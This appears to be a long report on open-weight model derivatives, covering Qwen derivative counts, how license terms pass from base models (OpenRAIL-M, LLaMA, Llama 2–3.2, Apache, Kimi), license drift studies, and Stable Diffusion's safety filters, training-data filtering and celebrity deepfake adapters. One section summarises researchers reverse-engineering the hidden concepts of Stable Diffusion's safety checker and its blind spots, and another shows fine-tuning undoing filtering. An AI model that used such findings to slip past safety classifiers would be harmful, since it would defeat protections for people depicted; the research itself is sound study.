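In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, in a report that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 the same month, in a statement quoted in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Timing cannot explain the difference, because Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, and reaching 300,000 at that pace would take about two years. By the end of November, 凤凰网 reported a total of just over 170,000.

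Part of the gap may come from derivatives hosted on other websites. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives totals of 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face and more than 300,000 overall, but has no separate count for ModelScope, the main Chinese alternative. A looser definition of a derivative could also account for much of the gap, since Hugging Face's own broad count had passed 200,000 by March. Hugging Face's narrower figure is safer to use because outsiders can check it against public tags, whereas Alibaba's total, as reported, came with no explanation of what it included.

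Comparisons between developers also depend on which models are counted in each family. In the August report, Qwen's total was 2.6 times that of all Meta's models and 4.7 times that of Llama alone.

Format conversions also add to the totals. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them. If the August total includes all 28,531, they make up nearly a fifth of it.

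Lambert and Brand exclude such copies, along with any derivative that has five downloads or fewer. They also count only derivatives whose named parent is on their list of about 1,500 leading language models. Spam still got through and distorted their figures for June 2024. The parent rule also excludes a fine-tune of a little-known fine-tune, because its parent is not on the list, even if it descends from Qwen. This loss could be substantial, since about a fifth of fine-tunes in the data of Laufer and colleagues had a recorded grandparent.

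Lambert and Brand's stricter count is still the better guide to which base models developers are choosing for new work, since a converted copy mainly shows that people want to run an existing model. The broader count is more useful for tracking licenses, because every converted copy is another upload of the weights, and its uploader has to decide what to put in the license field.

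## How license terms pass from a base model to its derivatives

A license grants permission subject to conditions. The conditions in a base model's license that matter most to derivatives are those on sharing, which set out what people must do when they pass on the model or something made from it. Anyone who uploads a derivative has to work out what the base model's license requires and repeat the right terms in the new repository. Some licenses make this much harder than others.

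### Stable Diffusion's use restrictions

Stable Diffusion came with a license called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (RAIL stands for "responsible AI license"). It lets people use, modify and sell the model without paying for it, but Attachment A, a list at the end, forbids certain uses. Users may not use the model to break the law, exploit minors, harass people, spread verifiably false information in order to harm others, or make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. One derivative's maker adopted the same list, which appears in AlphaNeural's *"Attachment A" from Stable Diffusion's original license*.

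The license, published by CompVis (2022), the Munich research group behind the original model, extends its use restrictions to derivatives in paragraph 4. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative, or lets others use it over the internet, must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement that governs its use. Distributors can otherwise largely choose their own terms. For example, a company can fine-tune Stable Diffusion and sell the result under a commercial license, as long as that license contains at least the same restrictions. This duty is narrower than copyleft, the rule in licenses such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) that a derivative must come under the same license as the original.

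The restrictions survive only if every distributor in a lineage repeats them. Suppose Ana fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and Ben downloads her version. If Ana leaves out the restrictions, Ben may never learn that they exist. If she includes them, it is still unclear who would act on a violation. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, objected that the clause requires distributors to make the restrictions enforceable but doesn't require them to enforce anything or specify who could. If Ben uses the model to harass someone, Ana has little reason to sue him, even though they have an agreement. The original developers might have a reason, but Ben has no agreement with them.

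Stable Diffusion also spread this type of license to unrelated models. Its license was adapted from the one for BLOOM, an open language model, according to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. Sonar, a software company, suggested that such licenses might catch on because people could hardly avoid Stable Diffusion, just as Linux had forced lawyers to come to terms with the GPL. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licenses with restrictions on use. In May 2026, the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) still ranked the OpenRAIL family third on Hugging Face, behind the Apache and MIT licenses, which impose almost no restrictions.

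### The LLaMA leak

Meta licensed the first LLaMA only for noncommercial research, but it lost control over who could use the model after about a week, when a torrent link appeared on 4chan in March 2023. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent can also supply pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy to remove.

Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites including GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub removed llama-dl, a script that fetched the leaked weights, but the torrent kept circulating. American law protects a website from liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material after a valid notice, so sites usually comply without a court having to decide whether the sender owns a copyright.

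People who got LLaMA's weights from the torrent had never agreed to Meta's license, but researchers who wanted to publish under their own names still had good reason to respect it. On 13 March, a group at Stanford announced Alpaca, which they had made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They released the examples and the training code but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. Alpaca also inherited a restriction from OpenAI, because an OpenAI model had written the examples and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. The group therefore limited Alpaca to academic research.

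Vicuna followed at the end of March. Its developers, a team from several universities, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. To comply with Meta's license, they published only the differences between the two sets of weights, and the Stanford group later did the same for Alpaca. If θ_L stands for LLaMA's weights and θ_V for Vicuna's, the published file contained

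θ_V − θ_L,

and users recovered Vicuna by adding θ_L back. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Vicuna, for example, the file contained 0.03. The file was as large as a complete model and useless to anyone without LLaMA.

Releasing only a file of differences from LLaMA's weights let developers share their own work without redistributing Meta's, but they could not check whether a user had received LLaMA from Meta or from the torrent. LoRA adapters also avoided redistributing the base model, since they contain only a correction to it. It is unclear whether a file of differences is legally independent of LLaMA, because nobody could have calculated it without LLaMA's weights. Other people uploaded complete copies of the weights.

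Some builders avoided the restriction by using a different base model. In April 2023 the software company Databricks released Dolly 2.0 for commercial use, having built it from Pythia, an open model from EleutherAI, and 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees. The OpenLLaMA project used LLaMA's architecture but trained new weights from scratch, so LLaMA's terms did not apply, and it released the model under the Apache license. A restrictive license can thus weaken a model's position as the default, because builders who want to sell something have a reason to choose another model even when the default suits them.

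### Llama 2 and its successors

On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a license that allowed commercial use and let people share modified weights. Vicuna's developers rebuilt their model on Llama 2 and released version 1.5 under its license, so they no longer had to publish only the differences from LLaMA's weights. The new license did not cover models already built on the first LLaMA. Without separate permission from Meta, their developers could lift the restriction to research use only by rebuilding them on a new base, as Vicuna's developers had.

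Llama 2's license requires any organization with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license from Meta, a clause that Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals. The clause counts users in the month before Llama 2 came out, so a startup that passed 700 million later would not need to ask. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* contains the same threshold with a new date. A company above the threshold could not safely avoid the clause by using somebody else's fine-tune, since that would still contain Meta's weights.

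Meta also prohibited using Llama 2 or its output "to improve any other large language model". It kept this ban for Llama 3 but dropped it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) marks up the changes between the two licenses.

The Llama 3.1 license relied more on attribution, judging by the wording in Diffchecker's *3.1 vs 3*. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must provide a copy of the license and prominently display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses the model or its output to train another AI model and then shares that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. For Llama 3.2, Meta also required every copy to include a text file with a set copyright notice, and required compliance with an acceptable-use policy published on a separate web page.

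The naming rule also applies to models that inherit none of Meta's weights. A developer who trained an unrelated network on text generated by Llama 3.1 would still have to name the result after Llama. A model tree would not show the connection unless the developer declared it.

Each model version also keeps the license terms it was released with. Someone who fine-tunes Llama 2 today is still subject to the 2023 ban on improving other language models, although Meta has since abandoned it. This is a clear case of path dependence, since two developers who do identical work this year can have different license obligations because their base models came out a year apart.

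### What Apache 2.0 requires

The Apache 2.0 license has no list of forbidden uses, no size limit and no naming rule. People who share a derivative must include the license text, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they have changed, but they can offer their own work on different terms. A builder may therefore fine-tune an Apache-licensed model and forbid commercial use of the result, but may not release a fine-tuned version of a noncommercial model under Apache.

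Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 license. Builders who switched to them from Llama were not bound by Meta's conditions in their new work. License terms are in this respect the easiest part of an inheritance to escape, because a builder can avoid them in a new project by choosing a base model with fewer restrictions.

### License drift

License drift occurs when a derivative model states a different license from its parent. Laufer and colleagues found it in about 48,000 (14.98%) of the 320,065 parent-child pairs they examined on Hugging Face.

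To see whether these changes had a consistent direction, they took the 20 most common licenses and counted the changes in each direction between every pair. If 70 child models changed from license X to license Y and 30 changed from Y to X, the drift was from X to Y. They found 140 such drifts, then looked for the ranking of licenses that best fitted them. That ranking agreed with 132 of the 140 drifts, and 84.26% of the individual changes were from a higher-ranked license to a lower-ranked one. If people had changed licenses at random, the figure would have been about half.

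Google's license for its Gemma models ranked first. Llama licenses, OpenRAIL licenses and a noncommercial Creative Commons license filled the next seven places. Apache 2.0, the GPL and several other Creative Commons licenses were in the bottom eight. Gemma's terms restrict how people may use the model and require anyone who shares a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. Yet when a child of a Gemma-licensed model listed a different license, that license was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

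The 84% is not a violation rate. MIT ranks above Apache 2.0, so a change from MIT to Apache 2.0 counts as following the ranking, but it breaks no rule if the uploader keeps the original notices. Some changes that follow the ranking even add restrictions, because one noncommercial license ranks below Apache 2.0. The 15% is also hard to interpret, because it averages over all parents, including the many with permissive licenses that a child has little reason to change. The share of children that drop a restrictive license could be much higher, and that share would show how well restrictions survive.

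Ajibode and colleagues looked at longer lines of descent. After SemFin predicted the missing license labels, the number of license chains they could trace rose from 60,965 to 131,356, and the number of distinct patterns, or sequences of licenses, rose from 250 to 419. The share of patterns with incompatible terms rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. Those percentages correspond to 87 of the 250 patterns and 154 of the 419, so each pattern seems to count equally, however rare it is. They do not mean that a third of models break their parent's license. The most common pattern by far was a single step under Apache 2.0, at about 35% after the labels were filled in.

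In the completed data, 40.4% of conflicts involved a noncommercial license followed by one that allows commercial use, and another 19.3% involved a license with AI-specific restrictions followed by an ordinary one. But a predicted label only estimates what an uploader would have written. An uploader who left the license field empty has not granted the predicted license or any other, so the completed chains are better evidence of uploaders' habits than of anyone's legal position.

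Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) divided the legal problems into three types in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*. The first is a mismatch, in which someone publishes a model under a license written for software or creative works. The second is what they call proliferation, in which derivatives break copyleft terms or carry inconsistent versions of them. The third is a conflict between licenses, which can be impossible to fix when models are merged. The GPL prohibits adding further restrictions, while OpenRAIL-M requires its restrictions to stay, so no license for a merge of a GPL model and an OpenRAIL-M model could satisfy both.

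Duan and colleagues also warned that license violations multiply from one generation of derivatives to the next. If a popular fine-tune has the wrong license, everyone who carefully copies that license repeats the error. Stricter copyleft might not help. In *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*, a comment on new model licenses that Duan had submitted to the Open Source Initiative, Chestek (2025) doubted that copyleft could work for models at all, especially when people train one model on another's output.

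The trend is less clear when measured by downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes licenses that allow open use as losing share, mainly to licenses with acceptable-use policies. However, its yearly figures show the share of downloads under acceptable-use licenses falling from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025, while the share under open-use licenses rose from 54.1% to 55.1%. Both can be true if acceptable-use licenses gained most of their share before 2023, soon after they became common. The largest increase was in the share of downloads going to models with no documented license, which rose from 17.3% in the period up to 2022 to 31.2% in 2025.

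### Why a new label may not change the terms

People who upload a model can license only the rights they hold. A fine-tune of Llama consists of Meta's weights with adjustments, and the person who made the adjustments owns, at most, rights in those adjustments. Putting "Apache 2.0" on the model's page therefore gives others permission to use the adjustments but not Meta's part. Similarly, a translator who releases an unauthorized translation for free cannot give others permission to copy the original novel.

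Someone who downloads the relabeled model in good faith may also be liable, because copyright infringement in the United States does not require intent. An honest mistake might reduce the damages without removing the liability. But this applies only if Meta has a copyright in the weights. Otherwise, Meta can rely only on contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta's licenses state that using the model counts as agreement, but a person who saw only an Apache label and did not know that Meta's terms applied could reasonably dispute that. People who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent could have made a similar argument, though many of them knew that Meta had restricted it.

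### Disregard or careless metadata

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. On this reading, builders drop restrictions because other people prefer models without them and nobody is likely to sue. The drift toward less restrictive licenses and the frequent loss of noncommercial terms both support this explanation.

The other explanation is that uploaders pay little attention to licenses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this, because it covers models whose labels already allowed almost everything. The researchers searched the repositories of 4,077 models labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (another permissive license) for the license text and a copyright notice. The text was missing from 95.8% of the models, and only 3.2% had both. Of the GitHub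 software applications they checked the same way, 74.2% had both.

A developer who wants to give a model away gains nothing by leaving out the license file. If people neglect this paperwork when it wouldn't burden them, they probably also neglect it when it would restrict them. Major organizations did no better, and only 1.5% of their models and datasets met both requirements. RedMonk found that almost 70% of Hugging Face models had no license.

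Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the license text and notices, a permissive label may not protect the people who rely on it. That seems too pessimistic when the labeler owns the model, because an owner who publicly marked it "MIT" would have trouble suing someone for relying on that label. Relying on a label is riskier when the person who chose it had no right to do so.

Carelessness can also explain the direction of the drift. If many uploaders enter "apache-2.0" out of habit, or their software fills it in for them, changes from Llama's license to Apache will accumulate even if no one chose to ignore Meta's terms. This is plausible because fine-tuning software already writes many model cards automatically. Poorly fitting licenses also contribute. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (2024), which introduces a tool for checking license compatibility, argues that many developers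 publish models under software or content licenses because existing model licenses are inflexible and there is no agreed standard.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier study of applications, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced 362,424 links between models and the GitHub projects that use them, and classified 35.5% as license violations. Most of these, 109,214 of 128,568, were cases in which a project with a permissive license used a model with an AI-specific one. If those cases were not counted as violations, the rate would be about 5%.

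Many of those cases may be harmless. A project's license normally covers only its own code, and a program that downloads a model from Hugging Face to each user's computer doesn't redistribute the model. Even a project that includes the model can license its own code under MIT, as long as the model's terms stay with the weights. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a compatibility table from the European Union to the same links, the violation rate was 3.2%, and with a table from an earlier study it was 1.1%. They defend their higher figure by saying that the other tables miss AI-specific terms. That is true, but comparing license labels can't show whether a project passed those terms on. They also found that a different choice of license would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts, which is more consistent with mistakes than with deliberate evasion.

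Carelessness probably accounts for most relabeling on Hugging Face, because it also explains omissions that benefit nobody. Low odds of enforcement may be one reason people are careless, so the two explanations overlap. Researchers could separate them by telling a random sample of uploaders about a license mismatch and counting how many correct it. Whatever the cause, the restriction is missing for the next person who downloads the model.

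### Enforcement and copyright in weights

There seems to be no reported court judgment against anyone for breaking OpenRAIL-M or a Llama license by sharing a derivative, but courts have enforced open licenses for ordinary software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that ignoring an open source license's conditions could amount to copyright infringement. That precedent helps a model developer only if copyright covers the weights, which remains uncertain.

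The argument against copyright in model weights is that a training program sets these billions of numbers by repeated calculation, and no person chooses or could predict any of them. American copyright requires a human author and some creativity. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort alone is not enough, so spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training would not qualify the weights for protection. The argument for copyright is that people choose the training data, the network's design and the training settings, and the law protects creative selection and arrangement in collections of facts. But that creativity may belong only to the dataset or the code, each of which can have its own copyright, and not to the resulting weights.

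Duan and colleagues list this uncertainty among the objections to their position that builders should take compliance seriously. Two other objections are that people need not follow a license they never signed, and that a model trained on another model's output is not a derivative of that model. Developers trying to control imitation are weakest on the last point. A model's output contains none of its weights, so even a secure copyright in the weights might not support a rule like Llama 3.1's naming clause, and Meta would have to rely on contract.

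If courts decide that copyright doesn't cover model weights, much of the license drift on Hugging Face will have been lawful, except where an uploader had agreed to the terms. If they decide the opposite, thousands of derivatives will have had defective permissions for years. Companies can't wait for a ruling, so they tend to treat licenses as binding or negotiate separate terms, as happened in the best-documented attribution dispute of 2026.

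### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. Users soon found references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

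Kimi K2.5 had an MIT license with one added condition. In Moonshot AI's wording for the earlier Kimi K2, commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display 'Kimi K2' on the user interface". The condition expressly covers "any derivative works" and sets no minimum contribution from the base model, so the extra training would not have exempted Cursor. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, Cursor's reported revenue was above the threshold, its interface did not mention Kimi, and Moonshot at first raised concerns about a possible violation.

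Moonshot soon changed its position. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss" and promised to credit the base model next time.

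Nobody established that Cursor had broken a license. An owner can always grant separate permission, and outsiders comparing Composer 2 with the public license couldn't see the arrangement with Fireworks. Studies that compare public license labels also miss private deals, though such deals can't explain many of the mismatches among thousands of hobbyists' uploads. Public exposure led Cursor to acknowledge the base within days, without a lawsuit, because people could recognize Kimi in the product and Cursor cared about its reputation. An anonymous uploader has much less to lose from such exposure.

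Moonshot went further with its next major model, Kimi K3, released in July 2026. It no longer calls the license a modified MIT license. Willison reports that companies selling access to hosted models must now sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative commercially if their total revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. This makes large hosting companies responsible for obtaining permission, and they are fewer and easier for Moonshot to find than the people who upload derivatives.

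## Stable Diffusion's safety filters and the image models built on it

Stable Diffusion's license prohibited harmful uses but could not prevent them. The developers also tried two technical safeguards in the model's first few months. Version 1 came with a safety checker, a separate program that examined each finished image and blacked it out if it looked sexual. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data so that the model would be less able to produce them. Models built on Stable Diffusion inherit the limits in its weights, but they have a safety checker only if somebody includes one.

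### The safety checker

The checker depends on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an image's embedding is usually close to that of a phrase describing it. The checker contains embeddings for 17 sensitive concepts, each with its own threshold. After Stable Diffusion generates an image, the checker calculates the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each of the 17. If any similarity is above the threshold for that concept, the user sees a black image instead.

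Three further concepts stand for depictions of children. When an image matches one of these, the checker lowers the other thresholds. For example, an image scoring 0.18 on a sexual concept with a threshold of 0.20 would normally get through. If the image also seemed to show a child, the threshold might drop to 0.17, and the checker would block the image.

The developers documented none of this. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked it out from the public code, which contained the embeddings but not the words they represent. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

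The list of concepts that Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocked was secret, but Rando and colleagues identified all 17 and found that they were all sexual. The checker therefore did not block violence or gore. It also missed some sexual images and blocked some harmless ones. For example, it rejected 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none of the same scene with Joe Biden. Because the list was secret, developers who relied on the checker in their own apps could not easily tell that they needed another filter for violence.

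The developers added the safety checker three days before the public release, and researchers who received the model earlier got it without one. Rando and colleagues argued that removing unwanted material from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter.

Whether the safety checker runs on a derivative model's images depends on the software used to make them. Hugging Face's Diffusers library includes the checker, and Stable Diffusion's model card lists running the model with it as the intended use. A company that runs the model on its own servers can impose a checker on its customers, but people who run a model at home decide for themselves whether to use one. The number of derivatives on a hosting site therefore doesn't show how many people use them with a checker.

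### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion version 1 was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to nearly six billion web images, with captions. The model card warned that the dataset contained adult material. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it also contained more than 3,000 suspected links to images of child sexual abuse. Outside checks had confirmed about 1,000 of them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) notes that LAION withdrew its datasets and later released cleaned versions.

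Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it or their derivatives. It is unclear how much the abuse images affected those models, since the suspected links made up less than one in a million entries. A model may also be able to generate such images without having trained on any, by combining what it has separately learned about children's appearance and sexual content.

### What changed in version 2.0

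A year before the Stanford report, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the company had filtered version 2.0 because of the risk of that combination. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," Mostaque wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means nudity and sex.) Companies that ran their own image models could screen each user's requests. Stability AI could not do this once people had downloaded the weights, so it had to remove one of the two kinds of image from the training data.

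Stability AI filtered the training images for Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a classifier from LAION that estimated the probability that each image was unsafe. *EVALALIGN* (2024), a paper on evaluating image generators, gives the cutoff for version 2.0 as 0.1. This was so strict that Stability AI discarded images scored at 0.15, 85% of which would be harmless if the classifier's estimates were accurate. The filter removed many ordinary pictures of people along with the explicit ones, and users complained that the new model was bad at drawing people. In December 2022, Stability AI released version 2.1, made by training 2.0 further. For most of that extra training it used a cutoff of 0.98, which excluded only images that the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe.

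Many users called the filtering censorship. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* reported that "a step back" was among the gentler comments on Reddit. A group called Unstable Diffusion, which already had its own model for explicit images, planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that anyone could fine-tune explicit material back in, and that nobody had given a good reason to publish a model trained on both children and explicit content. He also argued that a clean base is the better starting point because adding something to a trained model is much easier than removing it.

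Much of this anger was about the loss of artists' styles rather than nudity. Users of version 1 had learned to add "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy illustrator, to their prompts, but this no longer worked in version 2.0. Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers that guide the image. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, trained on undisclosed data, while version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data. According to Mostaque, OpenAI's data contained far more artists and celebrities, so the old encoder recognized names that the new one did not. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, likewise attributed the loss of explicit images to the cleaned data and the loss of artists and celebrities to the encoder.

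The Algorithmic Bridge claimed instead that Stability AI had deliberately removed famous artists' names from the image captions. Mostaque denied this, and the change of encoder is enough to explain what users saw. Stability AI may still have welcomed the result, since artists were already complaining that their styles were being copied. Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits.

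Version 2.0 is only a rough natural experiment on filtering because Stability AI changed more than the training data. Someone who rejected it because Rutkowski's name no longer worked in prompts might not have minded the loss of nudity.

### How much less explicit the newer versions were

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model that Stability AI released in July 2023. They collected 1,334 prompts that were likely to produce unsafe images and generated ten images per prompt with each model. They then ran version 1's safety checker, which works on images from any source, on all the results. On average, it flagged 20.9% of the images from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL.

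The drop of about a third between 1.5 and 2.1 suggests that the filtering worked, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Wu and colleagues selected 400 of the prompts from cases where an earlier image had been flagged. Version 1 had probably made many of those images, so the selection would exaggerate its rate. But version 2.1 had been through the extra training with the looser cutoff, so version 2.0 might have had a lower rate. The new text encoder may also have contributed to the drop, because a model that interprets sexual prompts less well is less likely to produce sexual images.

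SDXL had the lowest rate, but Stability AI did not disclose how it filtered the training data. Wu and colleagues could only guess that the company used a similar method.

### Which version people built on

Wagner and Cetinic examined 231,252 models on Civitai, the main site for sharing image models. Nearly all were adapters. In January 2025, at least 22 of the 30 most downloaded adapters were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Another five were for SDXL or Pony Diffusion, a heavily retrained version of SDXL. None of the 30 was listed for 2.0 or 2.1. *What Lurks Within?* (2025), a study of how to find out what shared image models can produce, also found that version 1.5 was the most common base for LoRA adapters on the site.

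Older models have had more time to accumulate downloads, which partly explains SDXL's small share. Age does not explain the absence of version 2.0, which was released only about a month after version 1.5. Most builders stayed with version 1.5 even though Stability AI's version 2.0 offered higher-resolution images.

The timing suggests that builders first refused Stable Diffusion 2.0 because it could no longer do several things they wanted, rather than because they were locked in to version 1. Version 1 had been public for only three months when 2.0 came out, so they did not have many adapters to lose. Later, the accumulated work probably did help to keep them on version 1.5, because adapters made for it did not fit 2.0 or SDXL. *MANTA* (2024), a study of choosing adapters automatically, described version 1.5 as having the "more robust ecosystem". It reported difficulty finding enough adapters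 for SDXL, whose images it judged only slightly better.

Unlike version 2.0, SDXL attracted builders, even though it produced fewer flagged images than version 2.1. Producing less nudity therefore did not by itself keep builders away from a base model. Some builders also added the nudity back. One of the two adapters listed directly under SDXL in the top 30 was designed to produce nudity and had about 363,000 downloads.

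### An experiment on training data

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured the effect of filtering by training the same image model repeatedly on collections of images that differed only in size and in the share that a classifier had labeled unsafe. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate and self-harm. The researchers generated 10,000 images with each trained model, using 9,000 prompts chosen to provoke unsafe results and 1,000 ordinary ones. Four classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's old safety checker, then evaluated the images. They flagged different numbers of images as unsafe but ranked the training conditions in the same order.

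Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had judged safe, and ran the test again. The main classifier gave these results for the largest collections, of about eight million images each:

| Unsafe share of the training images | Unsafe images produced | After fine-tuning on safe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
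| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The first 1.2% of unsafe images raised the rate by 4 points, while increasing their share from 5% to 9.6% raised it by less than 1 point. A filter that lets a small share through can therefore lose much of its benefit. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The rate was 20.6% with 96,000 unsafe images among eight million, but 26.2% with the same number among one million.

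Friedrich and colleagues' filtering removed only 1.2% of their original collection and did not measurably reduce image quality. Stability AI's much stricter cutoff probably removed many more harmless pictures, which may explain the complaints about version 2.0.

Even the model trained without any images labeled unsafe produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time. Mislabeled training images can explain only part of this, because the rate was still 13.6% after the researchers removed every image that any of the four classifiers had flagged. They concluded that the model could compose unsafe scenes from harmless parts, the kind of combination that worried Mostaque. A text encoder trained to avoid unsafe meanings reduced the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. The choice of encoder can therefore affect safety as well as the recognition of artists' names, which is another reason not to credit the filter with all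 the improvement between versions 1.5 and 2.1.

Filtering had a clearer effect on nudity than on most other categories. Including the original 1.2% of unsafe images raised the share of nude pictures in the model's output from 2.7% to 4.5%. Hateful and self-harm images showed no consistent relationship with the training data. Whether a scene is hateful often depends on its context, so there may be no particular kind of picture to remove.

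The important result for derivatives is that fine-tuning removed most of the benefit of a realistic amount of filtering, although nobody had tried to undo it and the pictures used for fine-tuning were all safe. Removing the original 1.2% of unsafe images had lowered the rate by 4 points. After fine-tuning, the difference was only 1.3 points, less than the variation between repeated training runs of the fully filtered model. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning improved the model's pictures in general, including the unsafe ones.

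Ordinary prompts produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, whatever the training data, so filtering made little difference to people who were not looking for such images. This may not hold for popular derivatives. In a small test, Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded standalone models on Civitai the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothing. Version 1.5 and SDXL showed the same bias less strongly, so the makers of the derivatives had strengthened a bias they inherited.

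Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found within the Stable Diffusion family. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues used a checker that detects only sexual content. Across the 17 models, nudity stayed roughly constant while hate and self-harm rose most steeply. Developers seem to have kept filtering for the category that the original checker covered and paid less attention to the rest.

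### Adapters that imitate real people

Some of the most harmful derivatives are adapters made to produce deepfakes of a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured how many were publicly available, using the descriptions, tags and download counts on hosting sites. For ethical reasons, they generated no images. On Civitai they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant a photorealistic imitation of a real person. These models had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022.

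Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar total using a different label. Civitai had marked 33,804 adapters, about 15% of those on the site, as depicting a real person. After removing duplicates and uncertain cases, they could identify 8,243 individuals.

Nearly all the people depicted were women. Of the 100 most downloaded models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man, and two depicted a mixed group. Most of these people were actors or musicians, but the full collection included someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample of 2,083 deepfake models that the researchers labeled by hand, 96% depicted women, and nothing in the descriptions suggested that anyone had consented.

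About 14.5% of the models tagged "Celebrity" were also tagged "sexy", and far fewer had tags such as "nude". These figures probably understate how many people meant to make sexual images, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose. Download counts are also a poor measure of harm, because one person may download an adapter and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures.

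A small number of people uploaded many of the models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. About half of the accounts had uploaded only one model.

Hawkins and colleagues counted deepfake models among the derivatives of Stable Diffusion, whose versions they did not separate, and of Flux, a newer image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Across Civitai and Hugging Face, 810 of 10,991 Stable Diffusion derivatives (about 7%) were deepfake models, compared with 1,271 of 4,358 Flux derivatives (29%). Uploads of models of celebrities also jumped in the month Flux came out.

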